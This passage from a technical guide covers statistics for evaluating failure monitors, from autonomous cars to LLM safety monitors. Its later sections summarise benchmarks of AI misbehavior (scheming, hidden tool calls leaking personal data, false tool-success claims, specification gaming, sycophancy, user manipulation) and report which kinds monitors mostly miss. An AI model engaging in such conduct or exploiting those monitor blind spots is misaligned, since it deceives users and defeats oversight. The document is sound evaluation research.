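Simulation is the only one of the three that can give a base rate, but plain random simulation is very slow for rare events. If an event has probability $\mu$, an estimate of $\mu$ from $N$ simulations has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$ (*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, 2022). $N\mu$ is the expected number of failures, so 100 failures give an error of about 10% and 10,000 give about 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, 1% accuracy takes 10 billion simulations.

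Importance sampling reduces this number. The engineer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each run a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated probability. Suppose heavy fog occurs in 0.1% of real drives but 10% of simulated ones. A foggy run gets a weight of 0.1/10 = 0.01, and a clear run gets 99.9/90 = 1.11.

| | Simulated runs | Failures | Failures caught | Weight |
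|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 0.01 |
| Clear | 9,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.11 |

Without weights, the monitor caught 48 of 59 failures, a TPR of 81%. With weights, the TPR is 36%, because fog is so rare that most real failures happen in clear weather. The weighted base rate is about 0.1%. The weighted TPR depends mostly on the nine failures in clear weather, so simulating more fog was a mistake in this case. Importance sampling helps when the conditions that the engineer simulates more often produce most of the real failures.

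The weights can also become extreme in long simulations. If a simulator changes the probability at every time step, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at all its steps. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 220 steps gives a weight below one in a billion.

### Including the frequency of distribution shifts

An ordinary test set says little about how often conditions change in use. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, proposed estimating this frequency while the system runs. They use an OOD detector to estimate what share of recent inputs comes from a shifted distribution, then combine it with the model's accuracy on each kind of input:

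$$\text{accuracy} = (1-s)\cdot\text{accuracy on familiar inputs} + s\cdot\text{accuracy on shifted inputs}$$

Here $s$ is the share of shifted inputs. The detector makes errors, so the share of inputs it flags, $t$, is not the same as $s$. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects for this:

$$s = \frac{t - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

If a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% flags 26% of inputs, then the share of shifted inputs, $s$, is (0.26 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 20%. On NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by setting, the model was right on 94% of familiar images and about 25% of shifted ones. If 20% of the images are shifted, its expected accuracy is about 80%, compared with the 94% measured in an ordinary test on familiar images.

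Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated image streams from five datasets, varying the share of shifted images. Their accuracy estimates were typically off by 0.01 to 0.1. When shifts were common, this error was often at least ten times smaller than the error from assuming the ordinary test accuracy. They also assigned costs to the outcomes for software that outlines polyps in colonoscopy images. Without a detector, using the software cost more than having a clinician check every input when more than about 40% of inputs were shifted. With a detector that called in the clinician, the threshold was about 90%.

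The method was usually no better than the ordinary test when shifts were rare, partly because a small error in the FPR can change the formula's result a lot. Suppose the monitor in the running example is a shift detector and 0.1% of inputs are shifted. It flags 2.078% of inputs, and with the correct FPR of 2% the formula returns 0.1%. If the engineer instead uses an FPR of 1.9%, the formula returns 0.23%, and with 2.1% it returns a negative number. The interval from 99,900 safe cases allows errors of about this size, a tenth of a percentage point.

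The method also needs shifted images that represent the shifts to come. The polyp model was right on 71%, 74% and 33% of the images in three shifted collections, so calibrating on one of the first two would give a very misleading figure for the third. Engineers without real shifted images can add noise to familiar ones, but this has the usual weakness of fault injection. The method assumes that the detector's TPR and FPR stay constant, but they may vary with the kind of shift.

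### Wrong labels

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows which cases are failures. In practice, people or language models label the cases, and even a tiny rate of labeling errors can badly distort the estimated rates when failures are rare.

Suppose labelers wrongly mark 0.1% of the safe decisions in the running example as failures. There are 99,900 safe decisions, so the labeled failures include about 100 safe decisions along with the 100 real failures. The monitor raises an alarm on 80 of the real failures and on 2% of the mislabeled decisions, or two. It appears to catch 82 of 200 failures, a TPR of 0.41 instead of 0.80.

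In general, if labelers recognize a share $r$ of the failures and wrongly mark a share $f$ of safe cases as failures, and their errors are unrelated to the monitor's,

$$\text{measured TPR} = \frac{\pi r \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) f \cdot \text{FPR}}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Labeling error | Cases labeled as failures | Alarms among them | Measured TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.01% of safe cases labeled as failures | 110 | 80 | 73% |
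| 0.1% of safe cases labeled as failures | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| 10 random failures labeled as safe | 90 | 72 | 80% |
| 10 failures that the monitor missed labeled as safe | 90 | 80 | 89% |

The measured FPR stays at about 2% in every row. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) found the same asymmetry in simulations of medical tests, where label errors distorted sensitivity much more than specificity when disease was rare.

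The most damaging errors take little work to find. An expert who rechecks the 200 cases labeled as failures will find all 100 false labels without looking at the other 99,800. Rechecking those cases won't find failures labeled as safe, and the last row of the table shows why those can matter. The monitor and the labelers may both miss a failure that looks normal, and the monitor then seems better than it is.

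*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles label errors when it estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. Pinterest has a language model label a daily sample of posts. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless views as violations, about half of the violations it finds are false. They therefore tune the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, and send the cases that most influence the estimate to experts. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

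Checking that the false-label rate is that low also means measuring a rare event. A tenth of 0.1% is 1 in 10,000, so by the rule of three, an expert would have to check 30,000 harmless cases and find no false labels.

Human labelers also miss more positive cases when positives are rare, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). Because the labelers all see the same low rate, they tend to make the same errors, and a majority vote doesn't remove those errors. Mixing known failures into the cases they review could help by making failures less rare, and it also measures how many failures the labelers miss.

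### Checking the alarms

Operators usually check alarms anyway, because each one needs a response, and a modest number of checks is enough to measure precision. If a reviewer checks 200 random alarms from the running example and finds eight real failures, the estimated precision is 4%, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 8%.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined 510 alarms from safety monitors for AI agents and found that 239 were false. They used two benchmarks, ATBench and TraceSafe. The intervals below are Wilson intervals calculated from their counts.

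| Benchmark and monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench, AgentDoG 1.5 | 56 | 30 | 53.6% | 41% to 66% |
| ATBench, Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% | 47% to 68% |
| TraceSafe, AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45.4% | 40% to 51% |
| TraceSafe, StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% | 31% to 49% |

This share is 1 minus the precision, although Yan and colleagues call it a high false-positive rate, so it depends on how many unsafe runs each benchmark contains. On a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, only 638 of 4,054 alarms were false, or 16%. For Granite Guardian, 26% of alarms there were false, less than half its share on ATBench. These figures don't predict the share in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are probably much rarer.

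Raising the threshold would not have improved precision much. Yan and colleagues reviewed the alarms in order of the monitors' own scores, starting with the least risky, and 50 of the first 104 (48%) were false, almost the same share as among all alarms (47%). When they ordered the alarms with a ranking model that they had trained on confirmed safe runs, 65 of the first 104 were false. The model's order could save reviewers time, but neither ranking gives information about the unsafe runs that the monitors missed.

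### Looking for misses among the silent cases

Measuring the TPR requires an estimate of how many failures the monitor missed. In the running example, the monitor does not flag 97,922 decisions, of which 20 are missed failures. A random audit of 1,000 of these unflagged decisions would find 0.2 missed failures on average, and about 82% of such audits would find none.

Each audited case stands for about 98 silent ones, so the audit can't produce a good estimate of the TPR.

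| Misses found in 1,000 checks | Estimated misses overall | Estimated TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 98 | 45% |
| 2 | 196 | 29% |

The true TPR is 80%, but no possible audit result gives an estimate close to that. If the audit finds no misses, then by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the silent cases could still be misses. That would be 294 misses and a TPR of only 21%.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, an apparent TPR of 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to each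 full group gives about 67 detected cases and 50 missed ones, so the corrected TPR is 57%.

The correction is unstable when biopsies find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found one case of disease instead of five, the corrected TPR would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also examined a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected TPR of 100%. One more miss would have lowered it to 70%.

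An auditor can improve the estimate by checking more of the silent cases with scores just below the threshold, where misses are more common if the score predicts failures well. The auditor divides the silent cases into groups by score, samples at random within each group, and weights the results by group size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses this design to audit language models' answers, grouping them by the models' stated confidence. The estimate is valid even if the stated confidence is unreliable, because its validity depends only on the random sampling and the weights.

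Suppose the running example's scores follow the bell curves used earlier for choosing a threshold. Lowering the threshold until the FPR is 10% would catch 15 of the 20 misses, so these 15 are in a fairly small group near the threshold. The auditor uses 800 of the 1,000 checks on that group.

| Group | Silent cases | Misses | Checks | Misses found on average | Cases each check stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
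| Near the threshold | 8,007 | 15 | 800 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Far below it | 89,915 | 5 | 200 | 0.01 | 450 |

The audit now finds about 1.5 misses on average instead of 0.2. If it finds two near the threshold, we estimate 20 misses and a TPR of 80%. If it finds one there, we estimate a TPR of 89%. These estimates are still rough, but far better than a choice between 100% and 45%.

*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) describes a more refined version for image classifiers whose targets make up at most 0.1% of a dataset. The program labels a few images, uses the labels to improve its estimate of where the positives are, and then chooses the next images to label. It estimated F1 as accurately as competing methods with as few as a tenth as many labels.

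The targeted audit works only if the score gives some hint of the failure. When the model confidently labels a dog "truck", its doubt score is near zero, so that miss lies far below the threshold. If all 20 misses were of this kind, the targeted audit would find 0.04 of them on average, about a fifth as many as a random one. *ReplayAudit* (2026), on checking whether a contractor has trained a language model as agreed, found the same effect in simulations. Targeted checking needed more checks than uniform checking when a fault left no trace in the training records used to choose what to check.

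Poms and colleagues search only the highest-scoring images and acknowledge that this can undersample misses. They accept the bias because restricting the search makes their estimates vary much less. This tradeoff is reasonable for comparing image classifiers, but risky for a safety monitor whose most dangerous misses may have the lowest scores.

Pinterest's system gives every post some chance of selection, however harmless it looks. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but a violation found in a post that was unlikely to be selected gets a very large weight. If the auditor in the example found one miss far below the threshold, it would count as 450 misses and push the estimated TPR down to about 15%. Dobi and colleagues check for estimates that depend on a few such cases. They also track the effective sample size, which is about 237 instead of 1,000 for the audit in the example.

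User complaints don't solve this problem either. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because people don't report content they went looking for.

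## Reporting results by cause of failure

Some failures are much easier to catch than others. A faulty camera usually leaves visible traces in the image, while a confident mistake on an ordinary photograph may leave none. An overall TPR combines both kinds, so the TPR measured on the test set can be wrong for the road if the mix of failures is different there, even if the monitor catches each kind as often as it did in testing.

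### The overall TPR is a weighted average

The 100 failures in the running example divide into three causes.

| Cause | Failures | Caught | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Unfamiliar object | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| Error on familiar input | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80% |

If $w_c$ is the share of failures that have cause $c$, then

$$\text{TPR} = \sum_c w_c \cdot \text{TPR}_c$$

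which here is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.80.

Suppose the operator fits more reliable cameras and sends the cars into busier streets. Of the next 100 failures, 20 are sensor faults, 30 involve unfamiliar objects and 50 are errors on familiar input. The same monitor with the same threshold now catches 19, 21 and 10 of them, so its TPR is 0.50. It misses 50 failures instead of 20, and its precision falls from 3.8% to 2.4%. The base rate is still 100 failures in 100,000 decisions, so an operator who tracked only that rate would not see the change.

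TPR can fall even when the car becomes safer. If the new cameras removed 50 of the 60 sensor faults and nothing else changed, the monitor would catch 32.5 of the remaining 50 failures on average, a TPR of 65%. But it would miss 17.5 failures instead of 20, so the car would be slightly safer.

The rate for errors on familiar input matters most after the shift and is also the least certain. With 2 of 10 errors caught, its 95% Wilson interval is about 6% to 51%. Even if the other two rates were exactly right, the TPR for the new mix could be anywhere from 43% to 65%. Testing more sensor faults would hardly narrow that range.

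### Coverage in fault-tolerant computing

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers faced this problem decades ago. They call the true positive rate of an error checker its "coverage", and they often measure it by fault injection.

In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) tested Delta-4, a computer network designed to keep working when one machine fails. In almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, they forced pins on the chips of one machine's network hardware to 0 or 1. In the best version of the system, 4,019 of the injected faults caused an error, and the network failed to tolerate 18 of those faults. Coverage, the share of error-causing faults that the network tolerated, was 99.55%, with 95% confidence limits of 99.34% and 99.70%.

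That small range had a large effect on predicted reliability. Under optimistic assumptions, the network would run about 2,000 times as long as a single machine before its first failure, but the limits on coverage alone moved this figure between 800 and 4,000. Arlat and colleagues also pointed out that coverage must be combined with how often faults occur, and that the relative rates of different fault classes could refine the estimate. *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) covers the statistics of dividing faults into groups and sampling each group. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for injecting faults into neural networks, similarly weights the failure rate for each range of internal values by how often the network produces such values in normal operation.

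Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, showed that coverage measured in one setting may not hold in another, because it depends on the mix of faults and the mix of inputs. A change in either can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. They contrast two uses of fault injection. Exposing a computer to stronger radiation of the same type as in normal use makes faults more frequent but leaves their mix about the same, so the measured coverage should hold. Inserting artificial bugs into competing software products to rank them may produce the wrong ranking, because each product's real bugs may be nothing like the artificial ones.

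Reporting a separate rate for each cause reduces this problem. In the running example, the overall TPR lies between 20% and 95% for any mix of the three causes, as long as the rate for each cause stays the same. But the rate for a broad cause like "unfamiliar object" can change depending on which objects appear, because a monitor that catches fallen trees may miss horses.

Evaluators should also count the failures that occurred, not the ones they planned. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injected faults into the tools AI agents use. Some faults had at most a 10% chance of occurring on any call, and the median run made only two calls, so these faults rarely occurred. Of 450 runs meant to include faults, 55 had none. An evaluator who counted such runs as failures would record a miss when the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

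### Causes and conditions

A false alarm has no failure cause, because nothing failed. None of the 1,998 false alarms in the running example belongs in any row of the table of results by cause. The monitor therefore has a separate TPR for each cause, but not a separate FPR.

Precision can't be split by cause either, because its denominator includes false alarms, which have no cause of failure. An evaluator could count all 1,998 false alarms against each cause in turn, which gives a precision of 2.8% for sensor faults, 1.0% for unfamiliar objects and 0.1% for errors on familiar input. But these numbers largely reflect how common each cause is. Doubling the number of sensor faults in the test set would raise the precision for sensor faults to 5.4% without any change in the monitor. It does make sense to report that the 2,078 alarms consist of 57 sensor faults, 21 unfamiliar objects, 2 errors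 on familiar input and 1,998 false alarms.

(False alarms do have reasons, such as a raindrop on the lens. If a monitor combines a blur detector with a detector of unfamiliar objects, each detector has its own FPR and precision. This is a split by detector, however, and a blur detector may also catch failures that blur did not cause.)

Unlike causes of failure, operating conditions such as rain, fog, the time of day and the language of a conversation are present whether or not the system fails, so an evaluator can calculate both the TPR and the FPR for each condition. In the earlier camera example, the monitor flagged 1% of safe decisions in dry weather and 11% in rain. Fog can be both a condition and a cause, but the number of failures in fog will differ from the number caused by fog, because a car driving through fog can also fail for unrelated reasons.

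It is easy to use the wrong weights when combining TPRs across conditions. Suppose it rains for 10% of decisions, but 55 of the 100 failures happen in rain. The monitor catches 53 of those 55 (96%) and 27 of the 45 in dry weather (60%), so its TPR is 80%. Weighting the two rates by the share of decisions gives 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.96, or only 64%. The correct weight for condition $k$ is its share of failures:

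$$w_k = \frac{s_k \, \pi_k}{\pi}$$

where $s_k$ is its share of decisions and $\pi_k$ its base rate. Popov and Strigini warn about this mistake and note that it can make the result too high or too low. Here it is too low because the monitor does best where failures are most common.

### Assigning each failure to a cause

Reporting results by cause requires a list of causes, and *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives one procedure for making it. A program sorted repair tickets into 11 clusters according to which repairs occurred together, and three experts merged these into six classes. A list based on real incidents stays close to the failures that occur in practice, but it omits any that have not happened yet.

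Some failures have several causes. Suppose 12 of the 60 sensor faults also involved an unfamiliar object, and the monitor caught all 12. The true positive rate for unfamiliar objects then depends on whether we count those 12 failures under that cause.

| Rule for the 12 shared failures | Sensor fault | Unfamiliar object |
|---|---|---|
| Count as sensor faults | 57 of 60 (95%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Count as unfamiliar objects | 45 of 48 (94%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
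| Count under both | 57 of 60 (95%) | 33 of 42 (79%) |
| Give them their own row | 45 of 48 (94%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

Under the third rule the rows contain 112 failures, so their shares no longer add up to 1 and the weighted average doesn't work. A separate row for failures with both problems avoids this and also shows that the monitor caught all of them.

An evaluator can sometimes find the cause of a failure by removing a suspected cause and running the system again. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, did this for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users. They gave a model a question with and without a misleading hint such as "I'm certain that the answer is D". They kept a wrong answer only if the model answered correctly without the hint and gave the suggested answer with it. This method misses a cause when another cause was also enough to produce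 the failure, because removing only one leaves the failure in place.

Other failures remain unexplained. Leaving them out of the results can make a monitor look better than it is, because an alarm often helps investigators find the cause. Suppose investigators correctly identify the cause of every failure the monitor caught and of all ten errors on familiar input, but of only one of the three missed sensor faults and three of the nine missed unfamiliar objects.

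| Cause | True result | Result after investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | 57 of 60 (95%) | 57 of 58 (98%) |
| Unfamiliar object | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Error on familiar input | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Unknown | none | 0 of 8 (0%) |

Without the last row, the overall TPR would appear to be 87%. A very low TPR in an "unknown" row suggests that the TPRs in the other rows are too high.

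*AutoMonitor-Bench* has no such row. It includes cases of a model gaming its instructions only when two reviewers agreed that the model did so deliberately and not through incompetence. This makes the labels more reliable, but it limits the results for these cases to clear-cut failures.

### Benchmarks that report each kind of failure

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of this kind of reporting. It adapted a fault injection method for computers to image classifiers, using 79 test sets of traffic signs and everyday objects. Each set mixed familiar images with one kind of threat. The threats fell into five types: new classes, adversarial attacks, noise, severe sensor failures, and shifts such as snow, fog or rotation.

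Ferreira and colleagues tested three monitors: one used the classifier's input, one its internal activations and one its output. They scored each result with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for random alarms and −1 for a monitor that is always wrong. On new classes, no monitor scored above 0.23. Across all 79 test sets, the three monitors did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and Ferreira and colleagues concluded that they were no more accurate than random alarms.

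The separate results vary more than that conclusion suggests. The input monitor scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in heavy fog. Both conditions count as distributional shift, so even dividing the results into five types of threat was not enough to describe this monitor.

However, some of the published rates look wrong. On everyday objects, the output monitor has a miss rate of exactly 81% for rotation, snow and fog, while its FPR varies between 8% and 32%. The miss rate should vary and the FPR should not, because the familiar images should be the same each time and only the threat changes. These tables may have the two classes swapped. A swap could reverse the sign of the MCC but would not remove the contrast between snow and fog. The benchmark is therefore more useful as an example of how to report results than as a source of miss rates.

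*AutoMonitor-Bench* applies a similar approach to language models that act as monitors. It contains 1,505 examples of misbehavior in three categories. Each is paired with an acceptable response to the same or nearly the same request. The table gives the miss rate and then the FPR for four of the 22 monitors when they were asked for a plain yes or no.

| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Gaming the specification |
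|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49%, 29% | 29%, 25% | 18%, 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47% | 33%, 21% | 10%, 65% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6%, 40% | 24%, 18% | 21%, 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52% | 49%, 14% | 38%, 47% |

The benchmark can report an FPR for each category only because each harmless reply has a misbehaving twin that places it in one. Strictly, these are FPRs for different types of request, which are conditions rather than causes of failure. In ordinary use, a harmless reply has no such twin, so it can't be assigned a category this way.

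The gap between TPR and FPR is a better guide than the miss rate to whether a monitor can tell good behavior from bad. Three of the four monitors have their highest miss rate on sycophancy, but they also raise few false alarms there, so they may just flag less often in that category. For the same three monitors, the gap is smallest on gaming. Gemini's gap is 24 points on gaming and 58 on sycophancy. The FPRs in every category are far too high for rare failures.

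### Failures of a kind the monitor has never seen

A monitor's high TPR on a cause of failure it was trained to catch is weak evidence about its TPR on other causes. This is hard to test with commercial monitors because their training data is vast and outsiders rarely know what it contains. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors on restricted data and testing them on failures left out of that data. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

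The training set has 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe, plus 533,620 general examples of following instructions. The seven test sets contain failures missing from both:

- jailbreaks;
- false claims that a tool exists or that a failed tool call worked;
- tool calls that the model hides from the user, such as sending personal data to outsiders;
- insecure computer code;
- scheming, where the model suspects a test and plans to cause harm later;
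- extreme sycophancy;
- attempts to control the user.

The main monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations like those in training. They then added two OOD detectors. One measures perplexity, or how surprising the text is to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal activations and those from training, which takes into account how much the activations normally vary. The combined score is

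$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda \, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce the TPR on familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not tune on the unseen failures.

In another test, they added six of the unseen types to a guard model's training data and tested the model on the seventh. The table gives the TPR for monitors based on the model Gemma 2 9B, each with an FPR of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

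| Failure | Guard model | Guard model with both OOD detectors | Guard model also trained on the other six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
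| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

The published averages for the first two monitors are higher, at 38.8% and 45.7%, because they include a set of familiar unsafe conversations. The guard model caught 90.8% of those, nearly three times its average for the unseen types.

The two kinds of tool deception show how a monitor can learn a misleading pattern from its training data. Tool calls in that data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the guard model probably learned that conversations with tool calls are safe. The perplexity detector helped little because it averages over the whole conversation, and only a few words in the tool-deception conversations were unusual.

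OOD detectors also flag harmless inputs that are new to them. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis detector added, it flagged 98.4%. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the rate fell to 7.6%, and the published average TPR stayed at 44.8%. This fix is easy, but it meant Swahili was no longer new to the detector, so the 98.4% is a better guide to how often the combined monitor would flag other kinds of harmless conversation that nobody anticipated.

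A little of this traffic is enough to cancel the benefit. If 1% of safe conversations were as novel as the Swahili ones, the FPR of the guard model with the Mahalanobis detector would be about 2% instead of 1%. At an FPR of 2%, the guard model alone has an average TPR of 44.1%, almost the same as the combination's 44.8%. The detector is worthwhile only if novel but safe conversations are rarer than that or if developers keep adding examples of them to the training data.

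Feng and colleagues conclude that more varied training data helps with only some failures and that developers should not rely on it alone. The last column supports this for insecure code. On average, though, training on the other six types raised the TPR more than adding both OOD detectors did, for all six base models tested. Part of the gain comes from the similarity between the two kinds of tool deception. To separate the effect of similarity from that of variety, Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on one extra type each and counted a failure as caught if any of these models flagged it. On most types, this did about as well as training one model on everything. But each of the six models had a 1% FPR, so together they could flag up to 6% of safe conversations, and the comparison therefore understates the benefit of varied data.

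Yang and colleagues also found that training on one category can make a monitor worse at others. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to spot safety violations in code. Its miss rate on these fell from 14.8% to 0.3%, but its miss rate on gaming in coding tasks rose from 43.3% to 89.9%. The FPRs again make the result less clear. On those gaming tasks, the FPR fell from 46.6% to 1.0%. Before training, an alarm was only 1.2 times as likely on gaming as on a harmless reply, and afterwards it was about ten times as likely. The trained monitor misses far more but would have much higher precision if gaming were rare. (The 1.0% is based on at most four false alarms, so the factor of ten is very rough.)

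These experiments suggest a routine test for any monitor that learns from examples of failures. Engineers leave out one cause, train the monitor on the rest, measure the TPR on the missing cause, and repeat this for each cause. If a share $u$ of failures in use is of unseen kinds, the expected TPR is

$$\text{TPR} = (1-u) \cdot \text{TPR}_{\text{seen}} + u \cdot \text{TPR}_{\text{unseen}}$$

With MOOD's detection rates of 90.8% for seen kinds of failure and 31.3% for unseen kinds, the guard model would catch 79% of failures if a fifth were of unseen kinds, and 61% if half were. Nobody can measure the unseen share $u$ in advance, but past incident reports give some idea of how often a new kind of failure occurs.

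### Four ways to average

Reporting a single figure requires a rule for combining the results for each cause. Suppose that, on average, a failure involving an unfamiliar object does twice as much harm as a sensor fault, and an error on familiar input does ten times as much, because the car is often traveling at full speed. The running example then has four possible averages.

| Average | Original mix (60, 30, 10) | New mix (20, 30, 50) |
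|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62% | 62% |
| Weighted by frequency | 80% | 50% |
| Weighted by frequency and severity | 54% | 28% |
| Worst cause | 20% | 20% |

The plain average treats every cause as equally common. MOOD uses it, which is reasonable for a benchmark because nobody knows how common scheming will be. But the average also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the causes. If the evaluator split sensor faults into dirt, glare and dead pixels, each with a TPR of 95%, the plain average would rise from 62% to 75%. In MOOD, merging the two kinds of tool deception would raise the guard model's average on unseen failures from 31% to 36%.

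Weighting each cause's TPR by its share of failures gives the ordinary TPR, which is the fraction of failures the monitor will catch if those shares are correct. This average is biased towards common causes, as AUPRC is, because it rises more when the monitor improves on a common cause than on a rare one.

Adding severity changes the question to how much harm the monitor prevents. If $H_c$ is the average harm of a failure with cause $c$, then

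$$\text{severity-weighted TPR} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \, H_c \, \text{TPR}_c}{\sum_c w_c \, H_c}$$

If the fallback always works, this is the share of failure harm that the monitor prevents. If the fallback works better for some causes than for others, each term in the numerator also needs a factor $e_c$, the chance that the fallback works for cause $c$. The severities are judgments that people will dispute, so a report should list them separately and include the unweighted figure. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* reports weighted and unweighted versions of its own measure, which is the share of possible fault-propagation paths that a test campaign has exercised.

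A monitor's true positive rate on any mix of the listed causes is at least its rate on the worst cause. Reporting the worst cause's rate suits systems with an adversary, who can choose the kind of failure. For example, face scanners need to detect photographs and masks held up to them, and ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a standard for testing such detectors. According to *ISO 30107*, an unofficial online summary, testers have to report the miss rate for each type of attack and one overall rate for rejected genuine users, and the attack type with the highest miss rate determines the security level.

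But the lowest observed rate is often low partly by chance. Suppose a monitor's actual TPR is 80% for each of ten causes, and the test set has ten failures of each. There is a 72% chance that at least one cause will show a TPR of 60% or lower. Dividing the causes more finely makes this worse, until every missed failure is its own cause with a TPR of zero. A worst-case figure should therefore be reported with its confidence interval and the number of failures used to calculate it.

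Two monitors can also have nearly the same average but very different weaknesses, so the average doesn't help an operator who is worried about one kind of failure choose between them. In MOOD, a guard model with 32 billion parameters had a published average of 36.0%, while one with 1.5 billion parameters and both OOD detectors had 36.7%. The smaller one caught more of the scheming (43.3% compared with 24.8%), but the larger one caught more of the attempts to control the user (86.3% compared with 74.2%).

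### A filled-in report

The table below reports the running example by cause and by condition. It uses the new mix as the expected mix in use and assumes that rain remains as common as in the test. The engineers trained the monitor on sensor faults and on some kinds of unfamiliar object, but not on errors on familiar input.

| Rate | Cases | Alarms | Result (95% interval) | Expected share in use | Severity | Seen in training |
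|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, sensor fault | 60 | 57 | 95% (86% to 98%) | 20% of failures | 1 | Yes |
| TPR, unfamiliar object | 30 | 21 | 70% (52% to 83%) | 30% of failures | 2 | Some kinds |
| TPR, error on familiar input | 10 | 2 | 20% (6% to 51%) | 50% of failures | 10 | No |
| TPR, unknown cause | 0 | 0 | No data | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| TPR, all failures, test mix | 100 | 80 | 80% (71% to 87%) | | | |
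| TPR, all failures, expected mix | | | 50% (41% to 66%) | | | |
| FPR, dry weather | 89,955 | 900 | 1.0% (0.9% to 1.1%) | 90% of safe decisions | | Yes |
| FPR, rain | 9,945 | 1,098 | 11.0% (10.4% to 11.7%) | 10% of safe decisions | | Yes |

The interval for the expected mix combines the three intervals above it and treats the shares as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals also assume that cases are independent.

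An operator in another city can keep the measured TPR for each cause and replace the expected shares of failures with its own. If 50% of failures there were sensor faults, 40% involved unfamiliar objects and 10% were errors on familiar input, the overall TPR would be 77.5%.
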